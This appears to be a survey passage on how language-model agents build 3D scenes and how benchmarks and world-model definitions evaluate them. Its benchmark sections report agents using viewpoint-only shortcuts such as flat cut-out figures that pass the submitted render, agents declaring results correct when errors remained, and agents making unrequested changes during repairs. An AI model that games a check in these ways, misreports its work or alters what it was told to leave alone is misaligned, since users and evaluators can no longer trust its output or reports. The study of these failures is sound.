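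Several factors may explain the result. A program can produce any arrangement a computer can calculate, while a declarative language covers only the relations its designers included. For example, a program can place chairs in a spiral with a short loop, but a declarative language needs a new command. Every new command makes the instructions to the language model longer and gives it more chances to make mistakes. Even after extensive prompting, models often mixed up the two directions in the "adjacent" command above, and such a mistake is visible only after the solver has finished. Solving also gets slower in crowded scenes, because the number of relations can grow with the square of the number of objects.

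Programs are also easier to repair without spoiling the design. A single number may set the spacing of every seat in a theatre, and changing it moves all the rows together. Gumin and colleagues tested this by comparing their program search with gradient descent, which adjusts each object separately. Gradient descent left fewer errors (0.5 per scene, against 1.1 for the program search), but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the program search's results in 61.4% of cases. Gradient descent had removed overlaps by pulling chairs away from their tables. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the students' majority on only 77.1% of scenes, so its preference is weaker evidence than the students' votes.

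Unlike a solver, the imperative method can't consider the positions of two objects at once. If a program places the desk too close to the wall for the chair to fit between them, later lines can't move the desk. The correction step makes up for this by changing earlier lines too, and it accounts for a good part of the method's success. In further votes, people preferred corrected layouts to uncorrected ones 74.3% of the time, and without correction the method's share of votes against DeclBase fell to 61.8%. With only 70 scenes, 61.8% is about two standard errors from an even split.

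The 94% figure probably overstates the gap to Holodeck. The researchers had to bypass part of Holodeck's pipeline to give it a fixed list of objects, and its layouts lost the relations that put small objects on top of larger ones, so computers appeared beside desks. GPT-4o chose the imperative layouts over Holodeck's 90.0% of the time on these 70 prompts, but only 74.2% of the time on another 66 where Holodeck had those relations. Some of that drop may come from the change of prompts, and Gumin and colleagues doubt that the missing relations made much difference.

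The choice of method may matter less for a small bedroom. Against DeclBase, the imperative method won 10 of the 14 small scenes and 19 of the 21 large ones, and it did better on orderly scenes than on chaotic ones. That pattern fits the explanation about loops and shared numbers, which are of little use in a room with six objects. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model might make fewer of the errors that each method has to correct.

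### Rendering the scene and revising it

SceneCraft (2024) gave language models a way to check a scene as they built it, much as a person furnishing a room in 3D software would look at it from time to time. It wrote code for Blender, a free 3D program, and revised the code using feedback from a vision-language model.

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Assistant*, built a more recent agent, SceneAssistant, on Gemini 3.0 Flash. The agent doesn't write full Blender programs. It has 13 commands, which create, move, turn, scale or delete objects and control the camera. At each step, the model receives a picture of the scene with a name on every object, a list of current positions, its own past commands, and warnings about collisions. It writes a short reason and then one or more commands. If the nightstand cuts into the bed, a suitable reply would be:

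```
{"type": "Translate", "args": ["nightstand", "Y", -0.15]}
```

The software carries this out and renders a new picture, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. SceneAssistant generates each object from a description instead of searching a library, so the agent has to look at a new bed to determine which way the headboard points. It can delete a malformed object and request another.

The software and the language model both help keep the scene physically valid. The software lifts anything that sinks below the floor. It also detects intersecting meshes, but the agent has to separate them. No program checks for floating objects, so a lamp in mid-air stays there unless the model detects the gap in a picture. The arrangement comes entirely from the language model.

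Ten people rated the results on 30 prompts. On the eight indoor scenes, SceneAssistant scored 6.9 out of 10 for layout, compared with 5.8 for SceneWeaver, another agent that revises its scenes, and 4.5 for Holodeck. On the other 22 prompts, Luo and colleagues compared it with reduced versions of itself. A version that wrote the whole layout in one go, without receiving pictures of the result, scored 6.3. One that received pictures and revised by rewriting the full scene file each time scored 7.0. The complete system, which revises with simple commands, scored 7.6. Revising from pictures therefore seems to add about 0.7 points, and the simple commands another 0.6. Raters were told to go by their overall impression and that zooming in was mostly unnecessary, so small faults may have had little effect on the scores.

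The agent's visual perception limits the method. Luo and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to identify whether a chair faced a table, and that it rarely moved the camera even when the picture was unclear. Newer agents work in Blender with stronger models, and inspecting their scenes from several viewpoints is a harder test.

### Four attempts to get around the limits of text

In all these methods, the language model describes space in words and digits. Four systems from 2026 change what the model writes, how it reasons, or what it receives as input, and one of them leaves almost none of the layout to the language model.

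SpatialGrammar, the scene language of Tang and colleagues, turns the layout into a small map. With north at the top and 0 for an empty square, the bedroom might look like this:

```
0                        0        0   wardrobe@180
0                        bed@90   0   chair@180
nightstand@90(L_on_top)  0        0   desk@0
```

The number after each @ is the direction the object faces, here in degrees clockwise from north. The note for the nightstand refers to a second, smaller map of its top, which holds the lamp. A program called a compiler translates the map into exact positions and puts every object on the floor or on its supporting surface. The model never writes a height, so it can't leave the wardrobe floating.

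The size of the squares is a compromise. With 1 m squares, the centres of the bed and the nightstand are 1 m apart from south to north, but they need to be 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 m apart to clear each other, so the two objects overlap by 5 cm. Squares of 1.5 m would solve that but leave the nightstand 45 cm from the bed. Small squares did worse, since the model has to keep track of how many of them each object covers. In tests by Tang and colleagues, 54.9% of objects collided on a 50 cm grid, 11.9% on a 1 m grid and 4.9% on a 1.5 m grid, but the 1 m grid met the most requirements.

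They also measured what each part contributes, using the same language model throughout. When the model wrote raw coordinates, it met 62% of the requirements, and 66.7% of the objects collided. With the map language, it met 83%, and collisions fell to 13.6%. Giving the model collision reports from the software eliminated collisions, and giving it rendered pictures raised the share of requirements met to 90%. Most of the improvement came before the model received any feedback. A language model with only 104 million parameters, trained only on synthetic examples, also learned to write the maps and met more requirements than Holodeck on rooms with several objects (62% versus 55%).

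R3L keeps relations and a solver but changes how the language model reasons about the relations. Words like "left" and "in front" depend on which way an object faces. If the model places the bed relative to the room, the desk relative to the bed, and the chair relative to the desk, it has to change its point of view at the bed and again at the desk to find the chair's place in the room. A chain of m relations needs m − 1 such changes, and one mistake about which way the desk faces puts the chair on the wrong side. Gu and colleagues found that placement errors rose with the length of the chain.

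R3L addresses this by grouping objects that belong together, such as the desk and chair, and arranging them first, so that the group then moves as one piece. The model also writes down estimated positions for every object, checks them for overlaps, and revises its relations before passing them to the solver. To measure how much this improved the relations themselves, Gu and colleagues switched off the solver's penalties for collisions and for objects leaving the room. Grouping and checking reduced the share of objects out of bounds from 7.9% to 1.6% and collisions from 3.1% to 1.0%. With the penalties back on, both averages were 0.0%. The language model's relations thus avoided most of the errors, and the solver removed the rest. R3L handles only objects that stand on the floor, so it would leave the lamp out of the bedroom.

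*NaLA* (Wan, Mao et al., 2026) argues that text works poorly as both input and output for a language model. A written description of a bookcase gives its outer dimensions but not the height of each shelf, and numbers written as tokens don't inherently represent distance. NaLA therefore uses other networks to compress point clouds, which are sets of points sampled from the surfaces of the room and each object, and feeds the result to the language model.

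For the output, NaLA divides each dimension of the room into 20 intervals, which are 20 cm long on the 4 m side. To place the nightstand at x = 0.25, the model picks the second interval, whose centre is at 0.30, and a small additional network then supplies the correction of −0.05. In training, the penalty for a wrong correction grows with the size of the error, unlike the usual penalty for a wrong digit. When Wan and colleagues retrained the model to write positions as text, 9.25% of objects were out of bounds, compared with 1.16% for the standard version. No solver or other step adjusts the layout afterwards, so the language model and its added networks produce all of it.

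*Repurposing 3D Generative Model for Autoregressive Layout Generation* (Feng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents LaviGen, which goes furthest. A language model reads the request and can suggest an order for the objects, but a 3D diffusion model places them. The diffusion model works on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels. Given the voxels of the room so far and of the next object, it produces the voxels of the room with that object added. Software compares the room before and after, finds the new region, and fits the object's mesh to it. The diffusion model uses what it learned about shapes and furnished rooms both to arrange the objects and to keep the layout physically valid. If the grid spans the 4 m side of the bedroom, each voxel is 6.25 cm wide and the lamp is only about three voxels across. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is too coarse for small objects.

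The table shows each system's score next to its best competitor's score on the same measure. SpatialGrammar's scores are for the agent version on rooms with several objects.

| System | Judged by people | Judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialGrammar | 9 professionals, visual quality out of 100: 77.6 (Holodeck 75.9) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, same scale: 73.6 (DirectLayout 69.9) |
| R3L | 150 participants, realism out of 10: 6.7 (Holodeck 5.3) | Gemini 3 Flash, same scale: 7.9 (LayoutGPT 5.9) |
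| NaLA | 20 graduate students, overall out of 5: 3.69 (LayoutVLM 3.47) | Gemini 3 Flash, same scale: 3.53 (LayoutVLM 3.24) |
| LaviGen | 43 participants, share of votes for overall quality: 55.6% (LayoutVLM 36.5%) | GPT-4o, sensible positions out of 100: 76.9 (LayoutGPT 80.8) |

Human judges gave R3L the clearest lead and also preferred its rooms in more than 90% of direct comparisons. NaLA's lead of 0.22 points is not much larger than the standard errors of the two averages, 0.11 and 0.14. The professionals rated Holodeck almost as highly as SpatialGrammar, although Holodeck's rooms lacked requested objects. Tang and colleagues think people favour uncluttered rooms.

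LaviGen's results are the most mixed. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying inside the room, 97.3 and 98.6 out of 100, compared with 81.8 and 94.9 for LayoutVLM. But when participants voted for the layout that best matched the meaning of the request, 38.8% of the votes went to LayoutGPT, which uses the older method of writing coordinates as text, and 33.5% went to LaviGen.

None of these studies compares all four systems, and their shared baselines perform too differently from study to study to link the results. Holodeck left 0.8% of objects out of bounds in the tests by Gu and colleagues and 10.14% in those by Wan and colleagues. People in the R3L study rated Holodeck's rooms much more realistic than LayoutVLM's (5.3 against 2.8), while the graduate students in the NaLA study gave LayoutVLM the higher overall score. Each team tested the competing systems on its own rooms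 and objects, so the size of a lead over Holodeck depends heavily on the study.

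## What multi-view inspection finds in scenes built by language models

A coding agent that builds a 3D scene usually also delivers a picture of it, taken from a camera the agent placed. That picture can't show whether the scene makes sense from the side. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups published benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in which evaluators open the scene and render it from other positions or measure its objects.

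*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on the same 223 tasks in Blender, such as recreating an exhibition booth or modelling a sofa to given dimensions. For 145 tasks, the agent also receives reference images or a video. Each task has between 6 and 22 yes-or-no criteria, 2,651 in all. When the agent has finished, a second agent opens the scene and renders eight more views, chosen to show what the criteria cover. It can move the cameras but must not repair anything. A vision-language model then judges the criteria about visible properties, about 42% of the total, and another agent, which can query the scene file, judges the rest. The vision-language model also grades each scene on eight qualities, including layout, realism and physical plausibility. The criteria and the grades each make up half of the score.

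GPT-6 Astra came first with 79.9 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 second with 73.0. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 94 of the 223 jobs, or 42.2%, and missed exactly one on another 64. Its average score on the criteria alone was 87.3%. Each job has about 12 criteria, so if failures were scattered at random, only about 20% of jobs (0.873¹²) would meet them all. The actual share is about twice that, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the jobs. A single missed criterion can still be serious, because one criterion may combine several conditions.

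To check the scoring, Fang and colleagues had three people compare each of 150 pairs of scenes. Where there was a majority preference, the automatic score matched it on 83% of pairs, but on only 69% of those with similar scores. Small score differences between models therefore mean little. The main model used for scoring, GPT-5.6 Terra, comes from the same company as the top-scoring model.

### Scenes that hold from one viewpoint only

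For one job, GPT-6 Astra had to build a scene of two people inspecting a soybean field. The people are visible from the agent's own camera but vanish in a side view, because the agent had cut each person out of the reference image and pasted the cut-out onto a flat rectangle facing the camera, with separate shapes for the shadows. A flat rectangle of width w, seen from an angle θ off its front, looks about w · cos θ wide, so the people appear half as wide at 60 degrees and disappear at 90 degrees.

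The two views are consistent because the file describes two cut-outs in a field. Game developers use flat cards for distant trees in much the same way. The method works as long as the camera stays roughly in front, but walking around the field would require new figures.

In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stage a trick photograph in which a person lies on the grass with raised legs so that the shoes line up with a distant tower. The agent set up alignment markers, calculated where they would appear in the image, and required an error below 0.000001. The shoes and tower lined up, but the person's body floated visibly above the grass. The alignment puts the shoes on the line from the camera to the tower, but it doesn't determine how far along that line they are or where the rest of the body goes. The agent should also have checked the body's height above the ground.

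Fang and colleagues don't count how many scenes rely on such shortcuts, so these cases show that strong models use them but not how often. Scenes that use them may also score too high, because when the added views conflict with the pictures the agent submitted, the visual judge gives priority to the submitted pictures, on the grounds that they are part of what the agent delivered. In the soybean case, though, the judge did record the flat cards.

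Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) found in *VibePrevisBench* that inspecting the file can also miss errors. Their 242 tasks ask an agent to build a plain grey scene with moving people and cameras, which a video generator can then use as a guide. Software compares the people's positions, the cameras and the timing with hidden facts about the intended scene. Separately, a vision-language model watches the video and rates whether a viewer could recognise what is in it. In one task, the reference showed riders turning, filmed at eye level, but a weak agent filmed them from high above. The vision-language model gave the video 95.5 out of 100, and only the stored camera position revealed the mistake. In another task, a car turned in frame as required and passed the software's checks, although it was just a dot on the screen. The software also missed most floating: when Chen and colleagues raised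 the people in finished scenes by a metre, the score fell by only 0.8 points out of 100.

### Correct objects, wrong arrangement

Ye and colleagues divided the requirements in their Unreal Engine construction tasks into four groups: identity and environment, content and quantity, attributes and materials, and spatial composition. All 14 agents did worst on spatial composition, where the best score was GPT-6 Astra's 0.587 out of 1. Some of those failures could come from missing objects, so Ye and colleagues looked at 387 spatial requirements for which separate checks had confirmed that the objects were present. Of these, 74 still failed, or 19.1% (95% interval 12% to 27%), so the agents clearly have trouble arranging objects even when they include them.

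*ReWorldBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes three tests, one of which tests arrangement without modelling. The agent receives finished objects, an empty building shell and a picture of the target scene, and only has to move and turn the objects. The evaluation software can identify which parts belong to which object, so it can accept a table leg that runs into its own tabletop and still report a chair back that runs into that tabletop.

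All eight models scored lower on physical validity than on layout accuracy. The two scores can differ because an object can be very close to its target position and still overlap its neighbour by a few centimetres. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 87.7 for accuracy and 67.6 for physical validity. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 71.2 and 58.5. GPT-6 Astra had written the programs for the target scenes, which might have given it an advantage, but it scored well below Claude Opus 5.5.

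Scores for physical validity also depend on the method of checking. When agents had to build whole scenes from pictures, the software had no list of which parts formed which object, so another agent looked for physical faults in renders and ran selected measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.6 on this task, compared with 58.5 in the layout test, but the tasks differ too much for the checking method to explain the whole gap. A person who rated the same kinds of fault gave slightly higher marks than the judging agent, averaging 3.80 out of 4 compared with 3.66, so the agent wasn't unusually lenient.

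Many arrangement errors replace an unusual arrangement with a more usual one. Wang and colleagues saw models align furniture with its surroundings when the picture showed it at an angle. Chen and colleagues measured a similar tendency in camera work. When the reference shot was from a low angle, 66% of the agents' shots came out at eye level, whereas eye-level shots went wrong only 9% of the time. Of the camera moves that should have circled a subject, only 4% did so and 47% went sideways instead.

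Chen and colleagues suggest that unusual requests are rare in the training data, so the agents produce familiar versions instead. They argue that misreading the picture would produce errors in both directions. That argument isn't conclusive, because an agent that can't make out an angle would do well to guess the most common one, which would also produce errors mostly in one direction. But every agent, strong or weak, filmed between 32% and 41% of its shots at the wrong height. If misreading were the main cause, the agents that read pictures best should have done better.

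### Reconstructing a given scene

Far fewer scenes can match a reference image than a text prompt. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of task with 11 configurations, each a model together with the agent software that operates it. Its 145 tasks comprise 65 single objects, 65 scenes and 15 interactive worlds. All 11 configurations did worse with references than with text, for objects as well as scenes. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest overall score at 66.02 out of 100, scored 79.87 on scenes from text, 60.95 on scenes from rendered images and 60.86 on scenes from real photographs.

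The gap of 19 points doesn't measure how much harder reconstruction is, because the two kinds of task use different formulas:

text: 0.6 V + 0.3 R + 0.1 D

reference: 0.2 V + 0.5 I + 0.2 L + 0.1 D

V is a grade for how the renders look, and D covers fine detail. R measures how fully the scene meets the stated requirements. L compares the positions of objects in the picture with those in the reference. I compares the structure, edges and colours of the two pictures and makes up half of the reference score. A careful reconstruction could lose points on it just for getting a carpet's texture wrong.

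Comparing models on the same kind of task avoids this problem. Qwen3.8-Max scored 81.98 on building objects from text, almost level with GPT-6.1 Sol's 82.10, but 43.97 on building them from several images, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 69.61. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on scenes from text but fifth on scenes from rendered images. A model's skill at inventing a plausible scene is therefore a weak predictor of its skill at copying a particular one.

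An agent could fail to copy a scene because it misreads the picture or because it can't build what it sees. In a small experiment on five video tasks, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a written description of the facts it needed to extract from the video. Its score rose by 14.0 points, compared with a gap of 16.7 points between the best and worst agents on videos. Five tasks with one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agent could build much more than it could extract from the video. The main results also suggest that reading the picture is a major difficulty, since the best and worst agents were 12.0 points apart on written scripts and 19.9 points apart on photographs.

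*SceneWright* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents enough information to calculate a scene's geometry. For each of 50 outdoor scenes, up to 189 m across, the agent receives nine images and the exact position, direction and focal length of every camera. If it finds the same corner of a building in two images, it can work out the corner's position in metres. The researchers compare the submitted scene with the true one without first shifting or resizing it to fit. They do not use vision-language models to judge geometry. Citing *LEGO-Anything* (2026), they say that such judges pick the geometrically better of two renders no more often than chance.

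In the strongest group, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, buildings stood an average of 1.7 m from their true positions, and the scale of the scene was off by 5%. In the weakest group, the errors were 4.0 m and 38%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores for layout, composition and geometry each varied by at least 0.40 across configurations, while the score for appearance varied by 0.24. A street can look right even when its buildings are nearly two metres out of place, although part of the difference in variation may come from the measures, since any two pictures of streets have a lot in common.

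Weaker agents may do badly partly because they estimate positions by eye when they could calculate them. Zhang and colleagues studied how the strongest agents worked and wrote instructions and small programs for examining the images closely, revising in rounds and measuring with the cameras. With these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 0.355 to 0.382 and GPT-6 Sol's from 0.383 to 0.429, still far below the 0.633 that GPT-6 Astra scored with the same agent software. When given a drone survey video, the agents looked at less than 1% of its frames, and their scores rose by only 0.009 on average over the nine images.

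### How closely the scores follow human rankings

Lin and colleagues compared their scores with people's judgments on 45 of the reference tasks, using four results for each. For each task, eight raters saw the reference and one picture of each result, without the models' names, and ranked the results by how faithful they were to the reference. This gave 360 rankings.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. Four results form six pairs. If two rankings put C of those pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, then without ties

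τ = (C − D) / 6.

If two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The average tau was 0.727 between the automatic scores and the raters, or about 0.8 reversed pairs out of six, and 0.679 between two raters, or about one reversed pair. The automatic and human rankings agreed on the winner in 79.2% of cases but on the complete order in only 44.7%.

The scores therefore agreed with individual raters slightly better than the raters agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the scores are more accurate than people, because any one rater may choose carelessly, and the average of many raters would probably be steadier. The ranking was also fairly easy, because each set included the best and worst results for the task, with at least four points between neighbours. Tau was 0.793 on the 25 tasks where the best and worst results were at least 30 points apart, and 0.644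 on the other 20.

The study did not cover tasks that start from text, editing or interactive worlds, and its raters judged from single pictures. It supports using the scores to measure how well a picture matches its reference, but not whether the far side of the scene makes sense.

GPT-6 Astra assigns the visual grades and is also one of the models being graded. It wasn't told which model had made each scene, but it might still favour work that resembles its own. The results on scenes from text show no sign of strong favouritism, since GPT-6 Astra came only fourth even though the visual grade makes up 60% of the score. It came first on interactive worlds, where visual quality also counts for 60% and there are no human rankings to check the result against.

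### Interactive worlds

For the interactive worlds, the agent builds an environment in Unreal Engine that a player can walk through and operate. Each of the 11 configurations attempted 15 tasks, which gave 165 worlds. Lin and colleagues used software to test three aspects of the interactions. The tests of single mechanisms check that each mechanism exists, has a visible effect when used, and doesn't respond to a player who is out of reach. The average score was 83.08 out of 100. The clearance tests check whether moving parts run into other objects, as a gate would if it swung through a wall, and the average was 20.82. The tests of multi-step activities require the player to complete a whole sequence without teleporting or resetting anything, and the world to end in the required state. The average was 30.26.

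Failures compounding across steps would account for some of the drop between single mechanisms and whole activities. If each of six steps worked independently 83% of the time, all six would work in 0.83⁶ ≈ 33% of attempts. The score of 83.08 averages partial marks, so it isn't a true success rate, but the calculation shows that activities can score low without a separate weakness in planning. The clearance score is harder to explain this way. A mechanism can pass its own test while its parts move through surrounding objects, which means the agent gave it a working motion without enough free space.

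These failures barely affect the published totals. Interactions make up 15% of a world's score. Clearance accounts for a quarter of that share, and activities for 35%. A world where no activity works loses about 5 points out of 100 (0.15 × 0.35 × 100). GPT-6 Astra's leading average of 61.28 mostly reflects how its worlds look and whether the required areas and mechanisms are visibly present. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) also reports a substantial gap between producing code that runs and constructing a physically coherent world.

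### Looking at renders without correcting them

Wang and colleagues tested how much an agent improves its scenes by rendering them from any side, which should let it find errors such as a floating object or a missing gap for a gate. They had GPT-6.1 Sol reconstruct 20 scenes from pictures, then gave it three rounds to inspect its renders and revise the code. The average score rose from 72.48 to 73.65 in the first round, fell to 73.28 in the second, and rose to 74.04 in the third. Seven of the 20 scenes ended with lower scores than they started with.

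The agents often identified a real error but failed to fix it. They frequently adjusted the lighting and left the geometry unchanged. When they did fix the geometry, they could damage something else. In a courtyard scene, the agent saw that a bench faced the wrong way, turned it and made other changes, and the score rose from 72.75 to 80.35. Over the next two rounds, it turned the bench further, moved it and shrank the lawn. Objects now intersected, and the score fell to 73.04.

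Chen and colleagues found the same weakness across 11 agents, which each viewed an average of 13 to 40 images per run. In the third of runs with the most viewing, agents looked at 3.3 times as many images as in the third with the least, but they scored only 0.8 points higher after correcting for task difficulty. In more than half of the runs with comments after a render, the agent wrote that the result matched the reference or looked right. Camera-angle errors were just as frequent in those runs as in the others. Luo and colleagues had also measured only a modest benefit from pictures in their simpler system.

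A check can miss an error even when the agent measures correctly, if the agent has misread the request. In *BlenderWorld*, the sofa was supposed to have 150 mm wooden legs on brass casters. Claude Opus 5 wrote a task note that included the casters in the 150 mm. It built 102 mm wooden legs on 48 mm casters, measured the total height and recorded a pass. The later inspection of the scene file showed that the legs were 32% too short.

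What an agent does after looking seems to matter more than how often it looks. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest group compared its scenes with the input images 17.9 times per run and the weakest 13.9 times, a fairly small difference. But the weakest group made 81% of its changes to materials while a main object was still in the wrong place, compared with 32% for the strongest.

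Models also have difficulty repairing scenes they didn't build, for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues planted geometric faults in finished scenes and asked agents to find and fix them. All eight models scored at least 72.5 on simple edits with explicit instructions, but on this repair task Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.5 and no other model scored above 40. Some agents put a floating chair back on the floor but missed intersecting objects elsewhere in the room.

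In the editing tasks of Ye and colleagues, agents made 187 repairs that restored everything they were supposed to. In 64 of these (34.2%), they also added or changed something they should have left alone. GPT-6 Astra completed more indoor repairs than Gemini 3.8 Flash (20 to 17), but fewer without unwanted changes (15 to 16).

### Progress between successive models

Each benchmark has its own tasks and formulas, so scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. Successive models can be compared within a benchmark, as in the rows of this table.

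| Study and measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, overall score | Claude Opus 4.8: 57.0 | Claude Opus 5: 73.0 |
| Same study, jobs with every criterion met | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.4% | Claude Opus 5: 25.6% |
| Same study, jobs with every criterion met | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.2% |
| Lin and colleagues, overall score | Kimi K3: 49.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 56.0 |
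| Chen and colleagues, scene check on scripts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 80.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 84.4 |
| Same study, scene check on photographs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 44.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 55.3 |

The share of faultless scenes rose much faster than the average scores. For Claude Opus, it grew almost fivefold in one generation. Large jumps are expected in this measure, because an agent that already meets most criteria needs to meet only a few more to complete a job. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also combines a new generation with a more expensive class of model, though the class may matter little. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost about five times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored at most 1.7 points higher on the scene check for any kind of input.

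Chen and colleagues stress that newer models gained 11 to 14 points on photographs but only 3 to 4 on scripts, and they interpret this as progress in visual understanding. But the older models already scored higher on scripts, so there was less room to improve. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 3.6 of the 19.2 points that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on scripts (19%) and 11.1 of the 55.8 points it had missed on photographs (20%). For the two Gemini models, the shares were 16% on scripts and 25% on photographs. Only the Gemini results therefore suggest that visual understanding improved faster than other skills.

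Different models share many of the remaining failures. Choosing the best of the 11 agents for each task would raise the top overall score in *VibePrevisBench* only from 77.7 to 80.6. In *BlenderWorld*, Claude Opus 5 met every criterion on 17 jobs where GPT-6 Astra didn't, but neither model did on 112 of the 223 jobs.

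## What a world model is and how to test for one

When a coding agent turns a bench the wrong way, an evaluator can open the scene file and check which way the bench faces. Most image and video generators don't produce a scene file. Before asking whether a generator has an internal model of the place it shows, we need to know what would count as such a model.

### From Craik's small-scale models to neural networks

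The idea of a world model is older than neural networks. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that people think by running a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads. For example, an engineer translates a planned bridge into numbers, reasons from those numbers to others, and translates the result back into a prediction of whether the bridge will bear a train. Machines can go through the same three steps. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies and give the height of the tide. Craik counted it as a model, though it looks nothing like the sea, because it works the same way as the tide in the respects that matter, or in his terms has a similar "relation-structure". An animal with such a model of its surroundings and its own possible actions could try out alternatives before acting.

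Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into machine learning around 1990. Sutton's Dyna program learned a model from experience and used it to plan. Schmidhuber described recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, as internal models for reasoning about the future. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the term.

Their system has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, z. A memory network, whose internal memory is h, estimates P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), the probability of each possible next list given the player's action a. A very small controller uses z and h to choose actions. In a car-racing game where 900 points counts as a solution, the controller averaged 632 points when it received only z and 906 when it also received h.

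Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller to play a shooting game, in which the player dodges fireballs, using only a version of the game generated by the memory network. A "temperature" setting controlled how random the generated game was. At the lowest setting, the monsters in the generated game stopped firing, and the controller survived there for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the real game it survived for only 193, fewer than a player moving at random (210). At a higher setting, the controller survived for 918 steps in the generated game and 1,092 in the real one.

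### A formal definition and a two-room example

The usual definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by acting. At time t the world is in a state sₜ, a complete description that includes the position of the camera. An action aₜ changes the state, and the camera records an observation oₜ:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),  oₜ = g(sₜ).

Here f is the transition function and g is the observation function, which does the same job as rendering. A world model is a learned substitute for f, and often for g, together with a way to infer the state from past observations.

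Suppose a flat has a kitchen and a bedroom, and the switch for the bedroom lamp is in the kitchen. The state is which room the camera is in and whether the lamp is on, so there are four states. The possible actions are walking to the other room, pressing the switch (which has no effect from the bedroom) and waiting. The door between the rooms is closed, so the kitchen looks the same whether the lamp is on or off.

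| Action | State afterwards | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Bedroom, lamp off | Dark bedroom |
| Walk | Kitchen, lamp off | Kitchen |
| Press | Kitchen, lamp on | Kitchen |
| Walk | Bedroom, lamp on | Lit bedroom |

Pressing the switch changes the state but not the picture. A system that predicts from the current picture alone can't determine whether the bedroom should be lit or dark at the end. A system that stores its last view of the bedroom will wrongly show a dark room. To get the last picture right, a system has to apply f to a part of the world that the camera can't see.

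If the outcome is uncertain, f and g become probabilities, T(s′ | s, a) and O(o | s′), and the system keeps a belief b(s), which gives the probability of each state. After an action and a new observation, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Suppose the switch works 90% of the time and a lit lamp shows under the door 80% of the time. After one press, the probability that the lamp is on is 90%. If no light shows under the door, the weight for "on" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the weight for "off" is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so the probability that the lamp is on falls to 0.18/0.28, or about 64%.

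*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines when a world model is "faithful". An encoder turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state z, and a learned function f̂ predicts the next z from the current one and the action taken. For the model to be faithful, predicting forward must first give the same z as letting the real world change and then encoding it, so f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. Second, two situations with the same z must have the same true state. A model that encodes whether a kitchen lamp is on but ignores the switch breaks the first condition, because it can't predict what flipping the switch does. A model that encodes only "kitchen" breaks the second, because it gives the same z whether the lamp is on or off.

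Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three well-known systems on deliberately simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and found that none had a faithful world model. Some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. To find out how, the researchers removed the parts of one system, TD-MPC2, that had been fitted to the task during training, and planned using only its predictions. Performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks for the versions that learned from pixels. The removed parts had been compensating for a poor model, so success at a task is not enough to show that a system has a good world model.

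### Rival uses of the term

People use the term "world model" in several ways. For many developers of video generators, it means a system that predicts future pixels. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that predicting pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail, and that a model should instead predict an abstract representation. Such a model would predict, for example, that a lamp will be on without predicting the shadows on the wallpaper. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) agrees that exact pixels shouldn't be the final goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed representation has lost.

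Companies that generate 3D scenes use "world model" for an explicit scene whose state is available as a file. Researchers who study the insides of networks often use it for any internal structure that mirrors the process behind the data. Their best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. The researchers' use is close to Craik's relation-structure, although Craik also required that one could run the model to get a prediction.

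Loose definitions of a world model are too broad, because many tasks fit the probability formulas without serving the purpose of a world model (*OpenWorldLib*, 2026). *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets three requirements: the internal state must cover more than the current observation, change in a way that helps to predict the future, and reflect the consequences of actions. A generator that produces plausible pictures without keeping track of anything fails the first requirement, and an unchanging description of a room fails the second.

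### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026) sorts systems by what they output. A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs state, in a form other programs can compute with. A planner outputs actions. In the flat, a renderer would produce a picture of the lit bedroom, a simulator would report that the lamp is on, and a planner with the goal of lighting the bedroom would output the action of pressing the switch.

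In the essay, World Labs calls simulation "the linchpin" and the most consequential of the three classes, and presents its own Marble as a step toward it. The company therefore had a commercial reason to rank the classes this way. According to its *Research & Insights* page, it has since released a newer model, Atlas, and announced that it is joining the chipmaker AMD.

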